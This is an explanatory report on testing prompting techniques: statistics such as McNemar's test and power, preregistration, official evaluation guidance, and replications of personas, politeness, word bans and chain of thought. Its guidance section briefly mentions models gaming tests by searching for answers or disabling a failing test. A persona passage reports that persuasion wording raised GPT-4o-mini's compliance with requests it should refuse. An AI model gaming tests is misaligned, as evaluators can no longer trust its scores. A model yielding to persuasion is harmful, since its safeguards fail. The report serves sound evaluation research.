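Fair coins would give a result at least this lopsided only about once in 200 attempts. By convention, researchers treat a z above 1.96 as statistically significant, because chance alone produces a z that far from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It also reduces the margin of error from 6 points to 4.

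| Comparison | Fixes | Breaks | Difference | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique against baseline | 70 | 40 | +6 points | 2.9 | +2 to +10 |
| Sham against baseline | 60 | 40 | +4 points | 2.0 | 0 to +8 |
| Technique against sham | 55 | 45 | +2 points | 1.0 | −2 to +6 |

The first row is good evidence that the technique as a whole raises this model's score on problems like these. The claim about checking depends on the last row, which is weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 about a third of the time, so the test has not shown a specific effect.

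The test has not ruled out a benefit from checking either. The interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a gain twice as large as the smallest one that matters. To conclude that checking adds nothing worthwhile, the evaluator would need an interval whose upper end was below 3 points.

The specific effect could be the whole 6 points or nothing, so the sham's gain of 4 points also does not show that a placebo accounts for two-thirds of the technique's gain. The difference between the technique and the sham, given in the last row, could easily be chance, even though the technique beat the baseline more convincingly than the sham did.

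### How many problems are enough?

The test in the example had little chance of settling the matter. If checking really adds 2 points, a test with 500 problems will produce a significant result only about 17% of the time. This probability is the power of the test, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two prompts that disagree on a share *d* of the problems and truly differ by an amount *δ*, the number of problems needed is approximately

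n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the aim of 80% power. With 20% disagreement and a difference of 2 points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.20 ÷ 0.02², or about 3,900 problems. A test for the 3-point difference that the evaluator cared about would still need about 1,700. The evaluator could have estimated the number needed beforehand by running both prompts on some of the tuning problems to see how often they disagree. The International Network recommends such a power analysis where possible.

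Its suggested split makes the shortage worse for small benchmarks. The evaluator in the example had 2,000 problems and could set aside 500, but the split would leave a 500-item benchmark with only 100 to 150 items in the evaluation set.

| Items in the evaluation set | Margin of error (95%) | Smallest difference found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 150 | ±7.2 points | 10.2 points |
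| 500 | ±3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 3,900 | ±1.4 points | 2.0 points |

These figures again assume that the two prompts disagree on 20% of the items. With 100 items, the technique's gain over the baseline would have come from about 14 fixes and 8 breaks, for a z of 1.3. With 150 items, it would have come from about 21 fixes and 12 breaks, for a z of 1.6. At either size, the one clear result in the example would no longer have been clear, and the comparison with the sham would have had almost no chance of detecting a difference.

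The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. The right split depends on the evaluator's purpose. A small tuning set makes the evaluator more likely to choose a mediocre prompt, while a small evaluation set makes it hard to know how good the chosen prompt is. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do may reasonably use most of the items for tuning. For a controlled test, which compares two prompts, it is better to tune on 100 items and evaluate on 400, which gives a margin of about 4.4 points. If both prompts were fixed before anyone looked at the benchmark, the evaluator can evaluate on all 500 items.

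Repeated answers can partly replace extra problems. If all the disagreement between the technique and the sham were random variation from run to run, eight answers per problem from each prompt would make 500 problems about as informative as 4,000. If each problem came out the same way every time, repetition would add nothing. Most real tests probably fall in between. The evaluator should average each prompt's eight answers to a problem before comparing the prompts across the 500 problems. Treating the 4,000 answers as 4,000 separate problems would overstate the precision, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

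How much repetition helps also depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. The report AI 800-3, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of similar questions. Enough repetition can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but generalized accuracy requires more questions. NIST uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the performance of each language model. On data from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method is most useful when a test involves many prompts, models and repeated answers. Counting fixes and breaks is enough when a test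 compares two prompts with one answer to each problem.

### Registering the plan and reporting the search

Evaluators who have made these decisions in advance can also put them on record, a practice known as preregistration. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a plan and register it before running anything. They can change the plan later, but they must document and justify each departure so that readers can compare the reported work with the original plan.

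Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which had strong incentives to hide evidence that a drug was ineffective or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials to be registered in advance, which tends to reduce false positives. An AI developer can similarly make a model look better, for instance by reporting only the benchmarks on which the model does well or by choosing the most favorable metric. Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models, contain very little information about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others.

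Preregistration is difficult to apply to prompts because nobody knows the final wording until tuning is over. The International Network calls preregistration best practice in its glossary, and describes it as finished before the evaluator starts work with the model. An evaluator of prompts could instead register in two steps. Before tuning, the evaluator would record the claim, the smallest gain that matters, the split of the data and the number of wordings to try. After tuning, and before the first run on the evaluation set, the evaluator would add the exact prompts and the planned analysis.

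Registration is easier to evade in prompt testing than in medicine. A drug trial takes years, but someone with the evaluation set can run a prompt on it in an afternoon, look at the result and then register the plan that produced it. A registered date is therefore stronger evidence that the plan came first if somebody else holds the questions. NIST has begun to offer this for models, though not for prompts. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the agency will test models on datasets their developers have not seen, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety for models that handle both images and text.

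With or without a registered plan, the final report should list every prompt the evaluator tried, including the failures. The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones. AISI researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Readers also need the full list to estimate selection bias. For example, if a prompt was the best of 20 on 100 questions, about 6 points of its lead may be selection bias.

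### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers most of this procedure but includes little on sham prompts. The International Network asks for separate data for tuning and evaluation, repeated trials, margins of error, checks on judges and full records. It does not ask for a sham prompt or an explanation of why a prompt works. It asks evaluators to record, for each change, "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". The "why" here is the evaluator's reason for making the change, which may be unrelated to the reason it worked.

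This omission is understandable, because the Network wrote its guidance mainly for people who measure what a model can do, and for them a prompt that raises the score has served its purpose whichever of its words was responsible. Interpreting results is also outside the document's scope. The Network does ask for something close to an explanation when it advises evaluators to read transcripts to find out whether a model solved the task or got its score by a shortcut, such as searching for the answers online or disabling a test that its code had failed. However, an evaluator can check how the model reached its answers in this way without knowing what the prompt contributed.

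AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments includes an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis, a pilot study and precautions against test data leaking into the tuning. The published summary of the checklist does not mention sham prompts or mechanisms. In the checklist, AISI also advises researchers to try every prompting technique that might improve performance. Each additional technique increases the selection bias, so this advice is safe only with a held-out set.

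NIST published the first public draft of its own voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report the results. The announcement mentions neither sham controls nor mechanisms. The International Network built its own document on the draft and still cited that version in July, but took no requirement for either from it.

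The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes nearest to requiring controls. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and internal validity, which usually means that the test supports the conclusion about cause and effect. If a company claimed that a particular instruction had caused a gain, comparing it with a sham would be a natural way to show internal validity. But the Network's summary of the appendix does not mention such a comparison, and a company that reports only a score makes no claim about the prompt that would call for one.

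Human uplift studies, another kind of evaluation, already use control conditions. They measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. The International Network leaves these studies to other guidance, and in November 2026 the US agency asked for comments on a draft about them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The internet search has a role similar to a sham prompt's, because it shows how much of the improvement people could have had without the model.

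## How have popular prompting techniques fared in controlled tests?

Popular prompting advice includes giving a model an expert role, saying please, threatening it, offering it a tip, and telling it that the user's career depends on the answer. Several of these techniques come from studies that reported gains. Researchers have since retested them on other questions and newer models, and most of the gains in accuracy shrank to a few points or vanished.

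### Repeat experiments on corrected questions

*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports the broadest set of repeat experiments, which covers six techniques and finds almost no significant differences. An earlier version, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), gives detailed results for five of the techniques on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

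Many benchmark items were ungrammatical, unanswerable or wrong. A simple program found punctuation errors in 10.9% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The researchers therefore picked 150 sound questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks. The models answered all 750 with and without each technique, and the researchers checked the automatic scoring by hand.

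| Technique | What it adds to the question | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0 points |
| ExpertPrompting | An expert role for the model | +1 |
| EmotionPrompting | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | +1 |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a highly or poorly educated user | −1 with either biography |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Significant gains on two Llama 3 models only |

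Chance could explain all the averages in the first four rows. The sandbagging row shows a test of an earlier claim that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated.

The emotional phrases had the most striking original claim, a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the 2023 study behind this claim emphasized the best of its 11 phrases. When they averaged the study's results over all the phrases, they got a relative improvement of 4.4% on tasks from BIG-Bench and 2.6% across all its benchmarks. A relative improvement of 2.6% would raise a score of 60% to about 61.6%. Much of the advertised gain was therefore due to selection bias.

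The replication used only 150 questions per benchmark, so even a gain of 8.7 points for one model on one benchmark was not statistically significant. The averages over all models and benchmarks are more precise, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

A result may have been correct even if later tests fail to replicate it. "Let's think step by step" added 61 points on an arithmetic benchmark in 2022, but newer models often write out their steps without being asked, so the baseline may already include the technique. This is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-3.5 often answered briefly and still did not benefit significantly from the phrase.

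### One hundred answers to each question

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used fewer questions and many more repetitions. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts. The researchers applied three standards for passing a question: all 100 answers right, at least 90 right, or at least 51 right.

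The choice of standard changed the result. The usual prompt for this benchmark includes an instruction to format the reply as "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. The table shows how many more questions the models passed with this instruction than without it.

| Right answers needed to pass | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | +8.6 points | +12.1 points |
| At least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
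| At least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The instruction may have made the models more consistent without changing their most common answer. But a scoring problem could produce the same pattern, because one unreadable reply in 100 fails a question under the strictest standard but has almost no effect on whether a majority of replies are correct. Anyone relying on the 12-point gain would need to know which explanation is right.

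Politeness had no consistent effect. One test compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on two models, using three passing standards, and only one of the six differences was significant. By the majority standard, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite wording, while GPT-4o did slightly better with the order.

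The effect of wording varied widely between questions. On one question, switching from one wording to the other raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and on another the same switch lowered it by about as much. With 100 answers per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap much above 20 points on any of the 198 questions, so the largest gaps are real. They are still weak evidence about the effect of courtesy, because Meincke and colleagues did not test a neutral paraphrase, and any rewording might have changed accuracy on the same questions.

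Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarizes the later reports in the series. Neither threatening a model nor offering it a tip significantly improved performance on difficult benchmarks. Performance on some individual questions again changed sharply, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones would benefit. Step-by-step instructions gave modest average gains on models without built-in reasoning. Gains on reasoning models were marginal, and those models took 20 to 80% longer to answer when given the instructions.

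The fourth report tested personas, such as "You are a world-class physics expert", on six models and about 500 difficult questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, expert roles brought no consistent improvement, even when the expertise matched the question. Asking the model to answer like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six models. A model given the wrong expert role sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. That part of the loss is easy to explain because the refusals are visible in the replies.

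The same group did find that wording had a large effect on compliance. With classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, GPT-4o-mini complied with 72.0% of requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 33.3%. Wording may therefore affect whether a model agrees to help more than it affects how well the model answers science questions.

### Reasoning models and the tests of 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Preet, Lin and Patel (*ReasonLab*, July 2026) compared seven techniques with a direct prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer. They used ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the same scoring program throughout. On the eight models that answered without built-in reasoning, the direct prompt averaged 48.3%, and five of the seven techniques scored higher.

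| Instruction | Gain over the direct prompt |
|---|---|
| Write similar questions first, then answer | +4.7 points |
| Gather information, make a plan, then answer step by step | +4.6 |
| Think step by step | +4.4 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.3 |
| Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.9 |

The differences among the five were not significant. Each technique serves as a control for the others, so the comparison suggests that their distinctive ingredients contribute little. For example, the engineer's role brought no significant gain over the plain step-by-step instruction. All five make the model write something before it answers, which is the obvious candidate for a shared cause of their gains. The other two techniques did not help. One repeated the prompt several times, and it failed even though the models tested included two Llama 3 models, the family on which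 Re-Reading had worked.

Preet and colleagues also tested four models with built-in reasoning, which write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. No technique changed the average score on these models by more than 0.51 points, and chance could explain all the differences. Turning on built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points, more than any of the techniques did, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1.

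These results are good evidence that step-by-step recipes have lost most of their value for multiple-choice questions on reasoning models. However, the four models were all open-weight, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. Preet and colleagues gave the company-hosted reasoning models only the direct prompt. They also used the techniques as published, without tuning them for each model.

Tone still matters for some newer models, though the effect is hard to predict. In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% on 50 questions with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. They repeated the test in *Mind Your Tone* (2026) with ten runs per tone, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points (82.6% against 82.2%). They then tried seven tones on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table shows four of the tones.

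| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-5-nano's by 11. The gain, seven or eight questions out of 570, is less certain than its significance test suggests, because the test treats the ten runs as the sample and so gives little information about new questions. The loss might not reflect lower ability, because refusals would count as wrong answers and a prompt like "I will destroy you" could plausibly provoke some.

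Two other studies of emotional wording found small average effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), fixed emotional openings usually shifted accuracy only slightly, in directions that varied with the task, the model and the emotion. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), most changes in accuracy were about 2% or less. Politeness may improve a reply's quality more than its correctness. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated 22,500 replies on qualities such as clarity and depth, and found that polite prompts raised the average rating by up to 11%, though not in every language or model.

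One possible explanation for some of these contradictions is that tone shifts a model's threshold for calling a text relevant, so the effect on its score depends on where that threshold started relative to the reference grades. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) studies models that grade how relevant a text is. A DeepSeek model was lenient with a neutral prompt and stricter with very polite or very rude ones. The reference grades were also strict, so its agreement with them rose, but the same shift would have lowered its agreement with lenient reference grades. The evidence is observational, and the rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain, so tone was not the only difference.

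Research on personas from 2026 mostly supports the Wharton result on accuracy, but it also shows why people like using personas. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered MMLU scores, with the shortest lowering them least. Personas improved ratings for writing and extracting information, and a "Safety Monitor" role raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 17.7 percentage points on one benchmark. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four prompting conditions on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences in quality, although the style of the replies changed substantially. Personas did best on advice in areas such as medicine and psychology.

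Tests on questions with known answers mostly do not show that "expert" personas make a model more accurate, though a user who likes their more professional tone may infer that they do. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is too narrow a measure for personas. It considers both benefits and drawbacks, and the drawbacks include specific claims about the world that the model has no support for.

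### When the sham works as well as the technique

A technique that raises scores, but not for the stated reason, is harder to assess than one that adds nothing. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), for example, researchers had trained a small model on French text alone and wanted to know whether it could use its French to answer questions in English. When they put a short French–English vocabulary list before each question, scores on three language tasks rose by 5 to 9 points.

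Part of that gain came from the answer template, which was French in the prompts with the list and English in the baseline. When the researchers used the French template throughout, the relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points, a list of random pairs added 2.60, and a list of tautologies added 1.60. The specific effect of the right vocabulary, measured against the random pairs, was therefore −0.27 points. The list helped a little for some reason unrelated to translation, and without the sham list the researchers would have reported that the model had transferred its knowledge of French to English.

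Jehu-Appiah asked models to reason in E-Prime, which is English without any form of the verb "to be", and reported gains of 14.1 points on causal reasoning and 15.5 on ethical dilemmas. Banning "to have" also helped. Jehu-Appiah proposed that a model thinks in the words it writes, so removing a word changes its thinking, and called this cognitive restructuring. For example, a model that cannot write "the cause is X" would have to describe how X produces the effect.

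The first experiment compared the bans only with an unrestricted prompt. The second, reported in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026), added two controls. One was a longer prompt with advice such as checking assumptions and considering counterarguments. The other was a ban on 20 filler words, including "very", "really" and "just". This ban is a good sham treatment for testing the theory because it has the same form as the ban on "to be" but removes words that have no role in logical inference. Jehu-Appiah predicted that it would have little or no effect.

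All five prompts began with the same instruction to reason step by step. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received 130 questions of seven kinds, from syllogisms to ethical dilemmas, four times with each prompt, for a planned total of 15,600 trials.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 83.0% | |
| Ban on "to be" | 86.7% | +3.7 points |
| Elaborated advice | 87.2% | +4.2 |
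| Ban on "to have" | 88.0% | +5.0 |
| Ban on filler words | 89.0% | +6.0 |

The sham gained the most, so if its gain counts as the nonspecific effect, the specific effect of removing "to be" was −2.3 points. The theory's other predictions did little better. It was right about the direction of the effect on five of the seven kinds of question, which would happen fairly often by guessing. It also implied that the ban's effects on different models would be correlated across the tasks, but the correlations averaged almost exactly zero.

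Jehu-Appiah accepted this result and proposed a new mechanism, in which any ban disrupts the model's fluent but shallow habitual phrasing and makes the model attend more to its reasoning. On this account, light bans work best because they interrupt often and require little rewriting. Jehu-Appiah compares the bans to a regularizer, a machine-learning constraint that keeps a model from relying on easy patterns.

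### A second look at the word bans

The experiment's only author, Jehu-Appiah, recorded the plan with a timestamp before scoring, but no outside party held a copy. The result went against Jehu-Appiah's own published theory, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the failure. The new account deserves more suspicion because Jehu-Appiah formed it after seeing the data.

Its main support is a claim that the four prompts helped in exact inverse order of depth, with the shallowest helping most. Jehu-Appiah ranks the ban on "to be" as the deepest, followed by the ban on "to have", the elaborated advice and the filler-word ban. For the claim to hold, the elaborated advice would have to beat the ban on "to have", but it didn't, even in the published totals.

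The mix of models also differs between those totals, because Jehu-Appiah's main analysis keeps only first attempts that obeyed the ban, and some models broke the bans much more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, contributed 512 answers to the control and only 103 to the ban on "to be". Averaging the six models' scores with equal weight removes this imbalance.

| Prompt | Published total | Equal weight for six models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
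|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83.0% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Ban on "to be" | 86.7% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| Elaborated advice | 87.2% | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| Ban on "to have" | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Ban on filler words | 89.7% | 89.3% | 90.5% |

With equal weights, the elaborated advice replaces the ban on "to be" as the weakest of the four. The three bans keep the inverse order in every column, but three items have only six possible orders, so this is weak evidence for a theory.

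The last column leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro because the analysis includes only 116 to 249 of its 520 planned answers per prompt. This model always reasons before it replies, so its reasoning probably used up much of the experiment's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. If so, a prompt that shortens replies would raise the score just by letting more of them reach an answer. The bans shortened replies by 5 to 34%, depending on the ban and the task, while the elaborated advice lengthened them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% with the filler-word ban and 50.9% with the elaborated advice. Without this model, the filler-word ban's gain falls from 8.8 points to 5.7, and its lead over the ban on "to have" falls to half a point.

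Jehu-Appiah also excluded replies in which the scoring program found no answer. These made up 5.4% of replies in the control condition, 5.3% with the filler-word ban and 7.8% with the elaborated advice. Counting them as wrong leaves the filler-word ban's gain at about 5.8 points and cuts the elaborated advice's gain from 4.2 points to about 1.9.

The length limit can't explain everything. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83.9% with the control prompt and at least 94.4% with each of the others, and it scored highest with the elaborated advice, which produced the longest replies. The control prompt may have scored lower because of how its replies were formatted. In Sonnet's answers to the ethical dilemmas, control replies averaged about 24 bullets, headings and similar marks, compared with 9 to 13 for the other prompts. One of the scoring program's rules takes the last letter in bold type as the answer,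 so it could more easily misread a reply with a lot of bold type. This is a guess, but someone could check it by reading a sample of the replies without knowing which prompt produced them.

Some evidence suggests that the filler-word ban has a real effect. Accuracy rose on 68 of 129 questions, fell on 24 and stayed the same on 37. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the ban made no difference (z ≈ 4.6). The gain also appeared both at temperature zero and with random sampling. But it did not appear in every model. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% with the control and between 79.3% and 82.7% with the three bans, although Jehu-Appiah writes that all six models improved under constraint.

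The gain may therefore be real for most of these models, but the first explanation for it has failed and nobody has tested the second. An evaluator who trusted the first explanation would have chosen the ban on "to be", the least effective of the three. Comparing all the prompts would have led the evaluator to the filler-word ban instead, and that choice could have been checked on new questions without a theory of why it worked.

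The new account already has a difficulty, because it requires filler words to interrupt the model more often than forms of "to be" do, and forms of "to be" seem to come up more often. The models broke the ban on "to be" in 46% of their first attempts, while even the model that complied least followed the filler-word ban about 80% of the time. By Jehu-Appiah's own reasoning, then, banning "to be" should require more monitoring.

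A better test would use another sham prompt, one that bans 20 words a model would almost never use in these answers, such as the names of tropical fish. This prompt would match the filler-word ban in form and length but would not disrupt the model's usual phrasing. If accuracy still rose by six points, disrupted phrasing could not be the cause.

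## How much of the gain from chain of thought has been explained?

The gain from chain of thought is closer to being explained than the gains from word bans or expert roles. Researchers have tested it against many kinds of control, and there is a mathematical theory of why writing out steps should help. The original gain was also too large to be luck. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's largest PaLM model eight solved problems as examples. The model solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when the examples contained only questions and answers, and 56.9% when each example also included a few sentences of reasoning.

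*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered immediately gave 27. When its prompt included worked examples, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. At least four explanations fit this improvement, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | How it would work | Control that tests it |
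|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | "23 − 20 = 3" stays in the text, so only one addition remains | Change or delete the steps |
| More computation | Each extra token gives the model more calculation, whatever the token is | Replace the steps with filler tokens, such as dots |
| Format | The examples show the model what a worked answer looks like | Use examples with wrong reasoning |
| Knowledge | Writing about the question brings up facts that the answer depends on | Put the reasoning after the answer |

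### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Wei and colleagues tried three changes to the reasoning in their examples. They replaced it with only an equation, replaced it with a row of dots (one for each character in the equation), or moved it after the answer. The table shows the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. ASDiv and MAWPS are sets of easier word problems. The letters puzzle is to join the last letters of two words. In the coin puzzle, a coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the task is to work out whether it is still heads up.

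| What the examples show | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | Letters | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

Writing dots in place of reasoning gave almost no benefit, nor did giving the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation gave most of the gain on ASDiv, about half on MAWPS and none on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote the equation 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6, but when it reasoned in sentences, it calculated a second score of 5 and a total of 9.

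Two of these controls are weaker than they look. The dots did not match the reasoning in length, because an equation for the apples has about a dozen characters while the reasoning has some 30 words. Putting the reasoning after the answer shows that the examples do not help merely by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. But reasoning can also supply facts that the answer depends on. In Wei and colleagues' example about whether a pear would sink in water, the reasoning begins with the density of a pear. A model that answers first can use neither the facts nor the intermediate results it writes down afterwards, so this control cannot separate the two explanations.

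The best evidence for the format explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who rewrote the reasoning in the examples so that it no longer led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the task is to find how many remain after they eat 35. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35, and then subtracts 6, which appears nowhere in the problem. The researchers tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

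| Reasoning in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Unrelated to the example's question | 11.0% |

Invalid examples kept 81% of the score but only 73% of the gain over the plain prompt (24.1 of 33.1 points). The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because valid examples did better on 134 of the 196 problems where the results differed (z ≈ 5.1).

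Valid reasoning may still matter despite this result. Wang and colleagues corrupted the examples, but the model's own replies remained about as sound as before, and when it got the right answer, it nearly always used valid steps. The model evidently already knew how to solve many of these problems. The examples mainly prompted it to write ordered steps about the question, which also fits the success of "Let's think step by step" with no examples.

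Testing whether a model's own reasoning matters requires changing that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and found no gain in accuracy from the dots. They ran up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for each question, which corrected the length problem in the earlier test. However, real reasoning raised accuracy substantially on only one benchmark, the algebra problems of AQuA (from 28% to 43%). On the other seven, its effect ranged from −4.7 to +4.4 points, so there was little gain for the dots to reproduce.

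Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On algebra, then, the model used the content of its reasoning rather than the exact phrasing.

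Experiments that cut or corrupt reasoning have a weakness, because the last sentence often states the answer and a model may just copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes two controls. One deletes the sentence "The answer is…" and leaves the steps intact. The other keeps 500 sets of correct steps but ends each with a wrong answer, so a model that copies the answer would reply differently from one that follows the steps.

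### Why written steps allow longer calculations

The computational explanation depends on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 94 in the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Each layer can use what the layer below it calculated for the current token and all earlier ones. Results therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. The model can send a result through the layers again only by writing a token, which is chosen at the top layer and enters the bottom layer at the next position.

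Suppose there are five cups in a row, with a ball under the first. The prompt lists three swaps: 1 with 3, 3 with 5, and 2 with 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. A model that writes "3, 5, 2" has an easy task at each token, because it needs only the last position and the next swap. It could follow a thousand swaps in the same way, with occasional errors.

A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list within its layers. It could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so it does not need a layer for every swap. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

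*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarizes the formal results, most of which come from Merrill and Sabharwal. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that split into many small calculations done side by side in a fixed number of stages. Following an arbitrarily long series of swaps is outside this class, assuming a conjecture that most specialists accept but nobody has proved. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve problems outside the class.

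Filler tokens do not remove this limit. If Qwen3-235B writes 100 useful tokens before its answer, a result can pass through up to 94 × 101, or about 9,500, layers in sequence. With 100 dots instead, the maximum is still 94, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed and so carry no result back to the bottom layer. The dots do allow the model to do more calculations in parallel, because each one has its own position in all 94 layers.

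Pfau and colleagues tested this on a problem that suits parallel work. Given a list of two-digit codes, a model has to decide whether there are three whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too. The codes 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model could use each dot to process a different pair of codes in parallel. A small model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

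The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Training with ordinary solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, did not work. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but warned against assuming the same of larger ones.

There is also evidence that models work through problems as they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal activity, on multi-step arithmetic. The probes' accuracy for each variable rose a few tokens before its value appeared in the text.

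The formal theory still explains less of the original gain than it may seem to. Without reasoning, LaMDA did no better than chance on the coin puzzle, which involves at most two flips. Dozens of layers are more than enough for two updates, and a model could solve the puzzle without sequential updates by counting the flips. GSM8K problems also take only a few steps. The theorem applies to problems of unlimited length, so it can't explain why a model fails on such short ones. That failure must depend on what the model learned to do in one pass.

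### When filler began to raise scores

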